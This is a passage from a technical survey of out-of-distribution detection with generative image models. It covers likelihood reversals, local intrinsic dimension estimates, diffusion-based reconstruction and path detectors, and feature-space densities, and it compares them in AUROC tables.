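Their example is a model of points in three dimensions that mixes two Gaussians, far apart from each other. The first represents the training data and is shaped like a sheet, wide in two directions and very thin in the third. The second represents OOD data and is shaped like a thread, wide in one direction and very thin in two. Let the wide directions have a standard deviation of 1 and the thin ones 0.001, and give the thread 1% of the weight. Apart from a constant that both share, the density at each center is the weight divided by the product of the three standard deviations:

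| | Sheet | Thread |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Product of standard deviations | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Weight ÷ product | 990 | 10,000 |

The center of the thread is about ten times as dense as the center of the sheet, yet only one sample in 100 comes from the thread. Making the thread thinner would raise its density without limit but leave its probability at 1%. Each further direction in which data can't vary shrinks the volume by a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits. For images with 3,072 values, a few hundred such directions could produce a gap of thousands of bits.

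The example also shows why reversals depend on the direction of the comparison. Suppose instead that the training data form the thread and the OOD data form the sheet. For the sheet's center to be as dense as the thread's, the sheet would need 1,000 times the thread's weight, so 99.9% of the model's samples would be OOD, which no reasonably trained model would produce. A model can therefore assign high density to simpler OOD data with almost no probability mass, but it would have to put most of its mass on more complex OOD data to do the same there.

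A small volume makes the error possible but doesn't explain why it occurs with images of house numbers. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues rely on the earlier finding that flows predict pixels from their neighbors, and they suspect that other kinds of model have a similar bias.

### Counting directions

Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which data can vary around a given point. The idea assumes that natural data lie close to surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs. A point on a circle drawn in a plane has a local dimension of 1, since it can only move along the circle. A thread also has a local dimension of 1, and a sheet has 2. For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9.

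Local dimension describes how quickly the probability inside a small ball around a point grows with the ball's radius. If the ball is wider than the sheet or thread is thick, doubling its radius roughly quadruples the probability inside it on the sheet but only doubles it on the thread.

The usual estimators of local dimension use a point's nearest neighbors in the data. They don't work for an unfamiliar input, because neither the training set nor the model's samples contain anything near it. Kamkari and colleagues instead calculate the dimension from the model itself.

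A flow maps noise points to images. The singular values of this map's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives, measure how much the map stretches or shrinks a small movement in each of $d$ perpendicular directions. Where a singular value is close to zero, moving the noise point barely changes the image. The estimate counts the others:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=\#\{i:\sigma_i(x)>\tau\}.$$

For the sheet, the singular values are 1, 1 and 0.001, so any cut-off $\tau$ between 0.001 and 1 gives the correct dimension of 2. The volume term in the flow's log-likelihood is minus the sum of the logarithms of these same singular values. Many tiny singular values therefore both raise the density and lower the estimated dimension.

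For a diffusion model, they adapt a method that uses the score function, the gradient of the log-density. When the noise is slight, this gradient points straight back toward the surface on which the data lie, at a right angle to it. The steps are:

1. Make more than $d$ copies of the input and add a little noise to each.
2. Evaluate the score function at every copy and collect the resulting vectors in a matrix.
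3. Count the matrix's singular values above $\tau$. This estimates the number of directions perpendicular to the surface.
4. Subtract that number from $d$.

For the circle, all the vectors lie along nearly the same line, so the estimate is 2 − 1 = 1.

Real models have no clean gap between large and small singular values, so the choice of cut-off $\tau$ matters. Kamkari and colleagues set it using only training data. They use local principal component analysis to count the main directions in which a training image's nearest neighbors spread out, and average the counts over images. They then search for the $\tau$ at which the model's average dimension estimate for 80 training images matches that average. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the calibrated cut-off gave an AUROC of 0.936 on SVHN, compared with 0.730 and 0.737 for two fixed cut-offs.

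### The two-threshold rule

The detector flags an input if

$$\log p_\theta(x)<\psi_{\mathcal L}\quad\text{or}\quad \widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)<\psi_{\mathrm{LID}}.$$

A low likelihood means little probability mass, as in the classical proposal. A high likelihood with a low local dimension also suggests little mass, and checking for this combination is meant to detect the house-number images. The detector accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high.

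The rule only roughly approximates mass, because mass depends on the product of density and volume. If the thread had half of the total weight, its center would be 1,000 times as dense as the sheet's, and half of all samples would come from it. Its dimension would still be 1, so a threshold between 1 and 2 would flag all of those samples. Choosing the threshold by its false-alarm rate limits the number of samples wrongly flagged, but these will probably be the plainest training images, such as an airplane against a clear sky.

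### Results on shared models

Kamkari and colleagues compared detectors on the same trained models. Their flow uses flexible curves in its coupling layers instead of Glow's shifts and scales, because Glow's samples contained artifacts. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Trained on | OOD data | Flow: likelihood | Flow: complexity correction | Flow: likelihood ratio | Flow: two thresholds | Diffusion: likelihood | Diffusion: two thresholds |
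|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.099 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The two thresholds correct the severe reversals, but CelebA remains difficult for models trained on CIFAR-10. Near-OOD data are even harder to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the flow's AUROC rose only from 0.521 to 0.562.

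In the last two rows, both corrections worsen a detector that already worked, as the PNG reference did with Glow. The ratio even ranks almost all faces as more normal than house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues tried different weights for the correction, and those that improved detection on reversed pairs worsened it on the other pairs. Setting the weight to zero would recover the 0.996, but few users know in advance that no reversal will occur.

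The ratio's results shouldn't count too heavily against ratios in general, because the same background method had worked well with PixelCNN++ and may suit this flow badly. Among the diffusion detectors, one based on reconstruction performed nearly as well as the two-threshold method, which beat it on five of eight pairs.

The dimension estimate may work partly because it reflects ordinary image complexity. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, compared several dimension estimates with PNG file size. On CIFAR-10, estimates from the score-function method had a rank correlation of 0.894 with file size. The two-threshold detector and the complexity correction therefore use similar information, and they may differ mostly in that one applies two thresholds while the other subtracts. Applying two thresholds to likelihood and file size would test this, but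 the published comparison replaces dimension only with the size of the likelihood's gradient. That version reached 0.722 on SVHN with the flow, so two thresholds are not enough without a useful second measurement.

### Choosing the thresholds without OOD data

A detector with two thresholds can reach the same false-alarm rate with many different pairs of thresholds. To draw a single curve, Kamkari and colleagues take the pair that catches the most OOD inputs at each rate, and report the area under the curve. Finding those pairs requires the OOD data, which the user of a detector doesn't have.

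The flow's results with each score alone show how much this matters:

| Trained on | OOD data | Likelihood alone | Dimension alone | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.014 | 0.987 |

In every row, the combined result equals the better of the two single scores. The evaluation allows either threshold to be set so low that it never flags anything, so the combination can't do worse than the better single score. Someone who knew which score to use for each pair could get the same AUROCs from that score alone.

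A user without that knowledge who tolerates false alarms on 10% of normal inputs could let each threshold flag 5% of them. The detector would then catch at least as many OOD inputs as the better score catches alone at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the dimension estimates for CIFAR-10 and SVHN followed bell curves of equal width, splitting the false alarms evenly at every rate would lower the AUROC from 0.936 to about 0.87 at worst. That would still be a large improvement on 0.063, and the user wouldn't have to guess whether the OOD data will be simpler or more complex than the training data.

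### The dispute over generated samples

Zhang and colleagues blame the reversal on estimation error. Kamkari and colleagues object that the reversal also appears when a model's own samples take the place of real in-distribution images. The flow's AUROCs were:

| Trained on | OOD data | Likelihood, real images | Likelihood, generated images | Two thresholds, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
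| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.007 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.014 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.239 | 0.724 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.970 | 0.970 |

A model's density is correct for its own samples by definition, so they argue that poor fit can't be the culprit here. (The diffusion results are less clear. For generated MNIST digits against FashionMNIST, the paper gives an AUROC of 0.000 in one place and 0.843 in another, where it used smaller subsets.)

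The experiment shows that a density can fit the in-distribution images exactly and still be higher for other images. But the result would be the same if estimation error caused the problem with real images, because replacing those images with generated ones doesn't correct the density the model misplaced.

The second row of the table is evidence of poor fit. If the flow matched the distribution of MNIST digits, real and generated digits would have the same range of likelihoods. Instead, real digits almost always score higher than clothes, and generated digits almost always score lower. Kamkari and colleagues suggest a reason for flows, based on work by Schirrmeister and colleagues. The parts of the noise point that describe fine detail cluster tightly around zero for any natural image, familiar or not, but have the full Gaussian spread for generated images, which is a mismatch between the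 model and its training data. They do not identify a cause for diffusion models.

Both accounts assume that the correct density of house numbers is zero or close to it, and both place the error in regions with too little volume to affect the model's samples. They differ mainly on whether a model that is wrong only in such regions counts as a poor fit. Kamkari and colleagues' contribution is to connect the small volume to a quantity that one can estimate from the model, which makes it possible to use the explanation to detect out-of-distribution data.

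### Later work on estimating dimension

The detector depends on dimension estimates that later work has found to be inaccurate. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* tested the score-function method, with its original way of setting the cut-off, on artificial data with known dimensions of 10, 80 and 200 in an 800-dimensional space. The average error was 715, because the method reported nearly 800 dimensions for almost every point. The calibrated cut-off avoids this failure, but it is calibrated to nearest-neighbor estimates, which tend to be too low for images. Kamkari and colleagues think that their detector works anyway because it only needs the estimates to be in the right order.

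The same paper proposes a faster estimator called FLIPD. Adding noise with standard deviation $s$ to the thread spreads its probability in two new directions, so the density at its center falls in proportion to $1/s^2$. The sheet spreads in only one new direction, and its density falls in proportion to $1/s$. In general, if $p_s$ is the density after adding the noise,

$$\mathrm{LID}(x)\approx d+\frac{\partial\log p_s(x)}{\partial\log s}.$$

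A diffusion model already describes the data at every noise level, so one calculation with its score function gives this slope. FLIPD's average error on the artificial data was 14.3, and it ranked the points perfectly. It took 0.13 seconds for a small color image, while the older method took 10.8 seconds. But on images, its estimates depended strongly on the network's architecture, and the automatic way of choosing the noise level failed with the networks that generate the best images. The paper suggests OOD detection as an application but doesn't test it.

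FLIPD's theory was also incomplete, since its inventors had proved it correct only for flat surfaces. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) call that assumption "highly unrealistic" in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* and address curved surfaces. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) sets the cut-off using ratios between singular values instead of their differences, and finds its estimates more robust to noise than those of local principal component analysis.

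*SupLID* (2025) applies local dimension to OOD detection in semantic segmentation, where a network labels each pixel of an image. The paper defines dimension by how quickly the number of neighboring samples grows with distance, rather than by a generative model's density.

*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that, at low noise and under mild conditions, a generated image's denoising loss, which many diffusion-based detectors use, equals its local dimension. Intuitively, a model can remove noise that pushes an image off the surface of plausible images, but it can't remove noise along the surface, because the result is another plausible image. The remaining error measures the number of directions along the surface. A detector that flags high loss at low noise therefore flags high dimension, and tends to accept simple images regardless of what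 they show.

The paper's main finding is that flawed samples, called hallucinations, had too high a local dimension. The measure's ability to identify them varied greatly with the noise level. The two-threshold rule flags only low dimension, so its second threshold would not catch them.

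## Diffusion models: reconstruction error, scores and paths

Diffusion models offer other signals besides likelihood and local dimension. Training produces a denoiser for every noise level. Suppose that $y$ is an input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added, and that $D(y,\sigma)$ is the estimate of the original input with the lowest average squared error. Then

$$\nabla\log p_\sigma(y)=\frac{D(y,\sigma)-y}{\sigma^2},$$

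where $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noisy data. The denoiser therefore also supplies the score function, which points from the noisy input toward the estimate and determines the smooth path from each input to noise. Researchers have built detectors from the denoiser, the score function and the path. The detectors differ greatly in cost, which papers measure by how many times the network has to run on each input.

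### Restoring a damaged input

A model trained only on faces should restore a damaged face well, but turn a damaged house number into something else. Older detectors tested this with autoencoders, which compress an input into a small code and rebuild it. The code has to be large enough for familiar inputs and too small for unfamiliar ones, and its size can't change after training. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, control the loss of information with noise instead, so one trained model can work at many levels:

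1. Add noise to the input at 100 levels, from slight to almost total.
2. Restore each noisy copy with the diffusion model.
3. Compare each result with the input in two ways: by the mean squared error of the pixels, and by LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares the internal features of an image classifier.
4. Express each of the 200 measurements in standard deviations from its average on held-out in-distribution images, and average them all.

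This takes 5,050 network evaluations per image. Using 25 levels instead takes 1,225 and lowers the AUROC by only about 0.006 on average.

Only a limited range of noise levels is useful. With a model trained on SVHN, restored house numbers still resembled the originals after 500 to 600 of the 1,000 noise steps. Restored OOD images began to look different after about 100 steps and barely resembled the originals by 400. Above about 700, so little of the input remained that the model was in effect generating new images. Graham and colleagues found no single level that worked for every pair of datasets, so they average over many. *Exploring Out-of-distribution Detection for Sparse-view Computed Tomography with Diffusion Models* (2024) also reports that the starting level strongly affects detection.

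*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduces Lift, Map, Detect (LMD), which hides part of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. LMD divides the image into an 8 by 8 checkerboard, hides alternate squares and has the model fill them in. It does this ten times, switching the hidden and visible squares each time, and takes the median LPIPS distance between the results and the original. This requires about 10,000 model evaluations per image.

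The size of the mask matters in the same way as the noise level. For a model trained on MNIST, with Japanese characters as the OOD data, the checkerboard mask reached an AUROC of 0.984, while a single square over the center reached only 0.479 because it removed too much of each digit. *Projection Regret* (2023) shows that even the checkerboard sometimes removes what identifies an SVHN image, so a model trained on SVHN reconstructs in-distribution house numbers poorly. With SVHN as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, LMD reached an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.974 for plain likelihood.

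### The choice of distance

Both groups tested pixel error and LPIPS separately on models trained on CIFAR-10:

| Method | OOD data | Pixel error | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and restore | SVHN | 0.402 | 0.985 |
| Noise and restore | CelebA | 0.703 | 0.505 |
| Mask and restore | SVHN | 0.155 | 0.992 |
| Mask and restore | CIFAR-100 | 0.548 | 0.607 |

The models restore house numbers with lower pixel error than the kind of photographs they were trained on, which is the same reversal seen with likelihood. LPIPS removes the reversal, but it uses features from a classifier trained on a large collection of labeled photographs, so the near-perfect results on SVHN depend partly on information from outside the diffusion model.

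LPIPS isn't always the better choice, as the CelebA row shows. Combining it with pixel error gave AUROCs of 0.979 on SVHN and 0.685 on CelebA. On CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.713 by using features from SimCLRv2, a network trained without labels. LMD's results were also weak in the experiments in *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024), which attributes them to perceptual distances that hardly differed between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

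### Why restoration error can reverse

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show that even a perfect denoiser can restore OOD inputs better. Let $D_P$ and $D_Q$ be the best possible denoisers for the in-distribution $P$ and an OOD distribution $Q$. If a detector restores everything with $D_P$, the average error on OOD inputs minus the average error on in-distribution inputs is

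$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\|x-D_Q\|^2-\mathbb{E}_P\|x-D_P\|^2}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\|D_P-D_Q\|^2}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

The mismatch is the extra error from restoring OOD data with the in-distribution denoiser instead of the best denoiser for OOD data, and is never negative. The difference in difficulty compares how well the best denoiser for each kind of data restores it, and is negative when the OOD data are easier to restore. The formula has the same form as the entropy decomposition of the likelihood gap, with the mismatch in place of the KL divergence and the difference in difficulty in place of the entropy difference.

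Their example has in-distribution data on two parallel sheets and OOD data halfway between them. In one dimension, in-distribution inputs are −1 or 1, equally often, and every OOD input is 0. When the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the denoiser can hardly tell −1 from 1, so its estimates stay near 0. The average squared error is then about 0.90 for in-distribution inputs and 0.09 for OOD inputs, the opposite of what the detector needs. When the standard deviation is 0.3, the denoiser can identify the original value of in-distribution inputs, and it moves OOD inputs toward −1 or 1. The detector works in this case because the error is about 0.001 for in-distribution inputs and 0.77 for OOD inputs.

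Less noise solves the problem here because the model can then restore the in-distribution inputs almost perfectly. It can't do this for photographs, because even slight noise destroys their fine detail. Smooth images have little fine detail to lose, which probably explains the reversal on SVHN.

### The path to noise

Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, don't restore the input. Their method, DiffPath, carries an image to noise and measures how quickly the image changes along the way and how sharply its path bends. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the network's estimate of the noise at step $t$, which is the score function multiplied by minus the noise's standard deviation. The simplest version works as follows:

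1. Carry the image to noise in 10 steps, with one evaluation each, and record $\epsilon_t$ at every step.
2. Calculate the rate of change, $\sqrt{\sum_t\|\epsilon_t\|^2}$, or the curvature, which replaces $\epsilon_t$ with its change from one step to the next.
3. Do the same for the in-distribution training images and fit a density to the results.
4. Flag the new image if its value has low density.

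Like a typicality test, this flags values that are unusually high or low. The diffusion model doesn't have to be trained on the in-distribution data, because switching to a new dataset only requires refitting the small density in step 3. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the OOD data, a model trained on ImageNet reached an AUROC of 0.856 using the rate and 0.965 using the curvature. The likelihood of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 reached 0.091.

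The method's motivation is a theorem that expresses the KL divergence between two distributions as the squared difference between their score functions, averaged and added up along the path. But the detector compares the lengths of the score vectors, and vectors of the same length can point in opposite directions. For example, photographic negatives look nothing like ordinary photographs, but their paths mirror those of the originals, and the curvature version scored 0.500 on negatives of CIFAR-10 images.

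Heng and colleagues therefore recommend a version with six statistics: the sums of the first, second and third powers of the entries of $\epsilon_t$ and of its changes. The odd powers keep the signs, and the AUROC on negatives rises to 0.994. Over 12 pairs of datasets, the AUROC averaged 0.931 with a model trained on CelebA and 0.850 with one trained on ImageNet, but it was only 0.590 and 0.580 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

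They also found a flaw that could affect many comparisons between image collections. Their ImageNet model takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, so CIFAR-10 images have to be enlarged, which blurs them, while CelebA images have to be shrunk, which doesn't. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999, but it fell to 0.502 when the researchers gave both collections the same blur by shrinking the faces to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging them again. Path statistics evidently respond strongly to blur, as likelihood does.

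Path-based detection also requires OOD inputs and valid data to follow differently shaped paths. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) warns that ordinary flow-matching models, whose training favors straight paths, can give OOD inputs paths as straight as those of valid data.

### Paths for medical images

Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, use a similar detector with only five evaluations. It took 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for a restoration method that used 100 evaluations. They tested near OOD images, such as scans of diseased patients when the in-distribution images come from healthy ones, and far OOD images from entirely different datasets. These are average AUROCs over six collections:

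| Detector | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Glow likelihood | 0.563 | 0.354 |
| Restoration with a diffusion model | 0.758 | 0.774 |
| Path, model trained on each collection | 0.778 | 0.983 |
| Path, model trained on one large medical collection | 0.833 | 0.937 |

Glow's far OOD average shows that likelihood reversals also occur in medical images. The path detectors avoid these reversals on average but are weak on some datasets. On images of kidney cells, the near OOD AUROC was 0.646, while a competing method that trains on synthetic outliers reached 0.834. On COVID-19 scans, the shared model's far OOD AUROC was 0.707.

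The shared model's performance depends on its training data. On near-OOD blood cells, a model trained on tissue slides scored 0.896, slightly better than the 0.886 of a model trained on blood cells. A model trained on a mixture of color medical datasets scored 0.775, and one trained on ImageNet scored only 0.597. A hospital with few images might still prefer a shared model, because a model trained on healthy blood cells needed about 10,000 images to approach the score of the one trained on tissue slides.

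### The ratio of slope to curvature

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, avoid following a path at all. At a chosen noise level, they compare the squared length of the score function with the curvature of the log-density:

$$T(x)=\frac{\|\nabla\log p(x)\|^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\nabla^2\log p(x)}.$$

For any well-behaved density, integration by parts shows that the numerator and denominator have the same average over in-distribution inputs. A Gaussian shows what the ratio measures. If each of $d$ independent values has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\nabla\log p(x)=-x/\sigma^2$, and each of the $d$ second derivatives is $-1/\sigma^2$. The ratio is therefore

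$$T(x)=\frac{\|x\|^2/\sigma^4}{d/\sigma^2}=\frac{\|x\|^2}{d\sigma^2}.$$

It is 0 at the center and close to 1 on the thin shell that holds nearly all the probability. Substituting it into the log-density gives

$$-\log p(x)-H(p)=\frac d2\,\big(T(x)-1\big),$$

so for this Gaussian, the distance of $T$ from 1 is just the single-input typicality test on a different scale.

The two tests differ when the data varies less in some directions than in others. If the variance along direction $i$ is $\sigma_i^2$, the same calculation gives a weighted average of the terms $x_i^2/\sigma_i^2$, with weights proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$. With two directions whose standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, the narrower one gets 99% of the weight, whereas the likelihood weights both terms equally. In photographs, the narrow directions are those that make neighboring pixels differ. The ratio therefore probably depends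 heavily on how smooth an image is, which is the same property that makes likelihood misleading.

Calculating every second derivative would take too much computation, so SCOPED estimates their sum from how the score function responds to a small change in a random direction. This takes about as much computation as one more evaluation. The full method uses two noise levels, so it needs the equivalent of four evaluations. Because the raw ratios vary between datasets and models, SCOPED fits a density to the in-distribution values, as DiffPath does, and uses the more anomalous of the two results.

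With a model trained on CelebA, SCOPED averaged an AUROC of 0.892 over nine pairs of datasets, compared with 0.918 for DiffPath. SCOPED scored 0.814 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but only 0.477 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Choosing the best noise level for the second pair would have raised its AUROC to 0.768, but that choice requires OOD data.

Barkley and colleagues also tested SCOPED on records of simulated robots, where it perfectly separated the data of two policies that had learned the same task from different random starting points. The two policies may be equally good, so flagging such a difference need not mean that anything has gone wrong.

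### Testing the noise itself

*The Signal in the Noise* examines only the noise point at the end of the path, which DiffPath discards. It uses two statistics to test whether the point's values look like independent Gaussian draws. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted values with those of a Gaussian. The other statistic uses the power spectrum, which describes how much of the variation occurs at each spatial frequency. For pure noise, the ratio of the spectrum's standard deviation to its mean is 1. A repeating pattern concentrates the variation at a few frequencies, which raises the ratio. The detector makes the two statistics comparable by ranking each against its values for held-out in-distribution images.

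DiffPath and this test can both work, even though DiffPath relies on unfamiliar images ending up as roughly Gaussian noise and this test relies on their final noise departing from Gaussian. The noise can be close to Gaussian and still depart from it slightly. Heng and colleagues had noticed traces of the original image in some of their final noise.

The test avoids much of the trouble with likelihood. With CelebA as the training data, it scored 0.986 on SVHN and 0.910 on CIFAR-10, while subtracting the PNG file size from the likelihood score gave 0.077 and 0.224. Over 19 distortions of CIFAR-10 images, it averaged 0.85, against 0.59 for likelihood. Among ordinary CIFAR-10 images, its scores were not strongly related to PNG file size, whereas likelihood and typicality scores were.

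The method scored only 0.60 on images with reduced contrast and 0.64 on fog, and it was worse than likelihood at detecting added Gaussian noise (0.91 against 1.00). Its false alarms on plain backgrounds show that simplicity can still cause errors. In-distribution images as a group should produce Gaussian noise, but a single unfamiliar image can too, which may be why the CIFAR-10 model did poorly on faces.

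### Anomalous regions in ordinary images

A CT scan with a small tumor is mostly normal, so a score for the whole image may miss it. *LACToS* scores regions by conditional typicality, which asks whether a region is typical given the rest of the image. The obvious approach is to remove one pixel, predict its distribution from all the others, and compare its negative log-likelihood with that distribution's entropy. This fails for several reasons:

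- Neighboring pixels almost determine the missing one. A pixel inside a tumor looks normal when the rest of the tumor is visible.
- The typical-set theorem concerns long sequences, and one pixel is a sequence of length 1.
- Every pixel needs its own set of predictions from the diffusion model.
- A color value says little about what a region contains.

LACToS therefore divides the image into superpixels, which are groups of adjacent pixels with similar colors. A 256 by 256 image might have 2,600 of them, with about 25 pixels each. The method treats the pixels in a group as independent draws from one distribution, which is an approximation. It also adds features from an image classifier to the color values.

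LACToS adds noise to the whole image, restores it several times, and uses the same restorations for all 2,600 groups, because filling in each group separately would still be too slow. The noise level is a compromise here too, since too little noise leaves the anomaly visible in the model's input and too much destroys the area around the anomaly.

The researchers compared LACToS with six detectors designed for industrial defects. Besides AUROC over pixels, they report average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous, averaged over thresholds:

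| Anomalies | Average precision, LACToS | Average precision, best other | AUROC, LACToS | AUROC, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tumors in CT scans | 0.432 | 0.316 | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Scars and prosthetics on faces | 0.118 | 0.080 | 0.852 | 0.849 |
| Scissors in X-rays of luggage | 0.057 | 0.055 | 0.961 | 0.964 |

The last row has an AUROC of 0.961 but an average precision of only 0.057, so on average about 94% of the pixels flagged as scissors are not scissors.

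LACToS is meant for data in which a region could normally take many forms. A method that compares the image with one average restoration may flag any form that differs from the average. LACToS instead uses the whole range of restorations. However, an anomaly can pass as normal if the training data contains a few examples of it. Specialized detectors still do better on industrial parts, which all look nearly alike.

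### Conflicting results for the same detectors

Later papers have rerun several of these methods on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with very different results:

| Detector | Original paper | Rerun by Heng and colleagues | Rerun by Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | – | 0.091 | 0.545 |
| Noise and restore | 0.979 | 0.390 | 0.944 |
| Mask and restore (LMD) | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.821 |
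| DiffPath | 0.910 | – | 0.729 |
| SCOPED | 0.814 | – | 0.658 |

Both reruns of the noise-and-restore method used 350 evaluations, so the number of evaluations can't explain why one scored 0.390 and the other 0.944. For SVHN against CelebA, DiffPath's AUROC was 0.979 in its own paper and 0.328 in the rerun. Small differences between published averages are therefore weak evidence of which detector is best.

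Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, identify some likely causes. Papers use different trained models, prepare images differently and allow different numbers of evaluations. They also define noise levels differently, so two detectors may run at different noise strengths without anyone noticing. To address this, Rouzoumka and colleagues hold the model, the images and the number of evaluations constant, and match noise levels by signal-to-noise ratio. Under these conditions, they found that activations from two internal layers, read during a single evaluation, contain much of the useful information.

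Javid and colleagues combine restoration error with a measure of how strongly an internal layer of the network responds to small changes in the noisy input. Their detector needs 197 evaluations and 0.28 seconds per image, whereas LMD took 191 seconds on the same hardware. Over 12 dataset pairs, its average AUROC was 0.897, compared with 0.817 for restoration error alone. For models trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.618 to 0.876, while most of the other detectors performed close to chance on that pair. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and faces as the OOD data, it scored only 0.544.

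## Densities over learned features

A detector can score the internal features of a pretrained network instead of pixels. These features, also called an embedding, are a vector of numbers that the network computes from each image shortly before its output. The detector runs in-distribution images through the network, fits a density to their vectors, and flags a new image if its vector has low density. The network usually stays frozen, meaning it isn't trained further.

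Modelling the density of learned features changes the coordinates, and the ranking of densities depends on the coordinates. Unlike the earlier examples, this change also discards information, so two different images can have the same features. Losing information can't help an ideal detector, because any test on the features is also a test on the pixels. It can help a detector that uses only the in-distribution density, if the network discards the smoothness and fine texture that dominate pixel likelihoods and keeps information about what the image shows. Choosing a network therefore means assuming that the differences it preserves are the ones that matter. Li and colleagues argue that a good representation would keep the attributes that separate in-distribution from OOD inputs and ideally nothing else, but those attributes depend on what the user wants to detect.

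### Flows and diffusion models on features

Kirichenko and colleagues passed three image collections through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained RealNVP flows on its features. The AUROCs changed as follows:

| Trained on | OOD data | Flow on pixels | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
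| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

Each feature vector has 1,792 values and each image has 3,072, so the researchers argue that high dimension alone can't explain why the flow fails on pixels. None of the three datasets is part of ImageNet, but EfficientNet had learned from ImageNet's labels which differences between photographs matter, and the flow used the resulting features.

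Järve and colleagues removed this outside help. Their features came from ResNet-18 classifiers trained only on the in-distribution images and their labels. They fitted a diffusion model to the features and compared its likelihood with a simple Gaussian that ignores correlations between features, and with the distance to the nearest training features:

| In-distribution data | OOD data | Diffusion likelihood | Gaussian | Nearest neighbors |
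|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.873 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.917 | 0.754 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.638 | 0.772 | 0.932 |

The likelihood reached 0.933 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so removing the reversal doesn't require a network trained on outside images. On the two CIFAR collections, the better density model was also the better detector. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the diffusion model was barely better than guessing on near OOD images and did worse than the Gaussian. The researchers suspect that it was too small to represent so many classes. Nearest-neighbor distance scored best in every row, although it needs no training beyond the classifier's, while the diffusion model took between three and 19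 hours to train on a graphics processor.

### Larger pretrained networks

The developers of SCOPED tested much larger networks in May 2026, in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They covered 59 combinations of network and task, and compared two detectors that need only unlabeled in-distribution data. One fits a single Gaussian to the features, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and scores a feature vector $z$ by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

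$$(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far $z$ lies from the mean, counting each direction in units of its own standard deviation. Another detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and calculates the SCOPED ratio of slope to curvature in that feature space.

The image networks included DINOv3, a family trained without labels, in small, base and large versions. These are the AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance:

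| In-distribution data | OOD data | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
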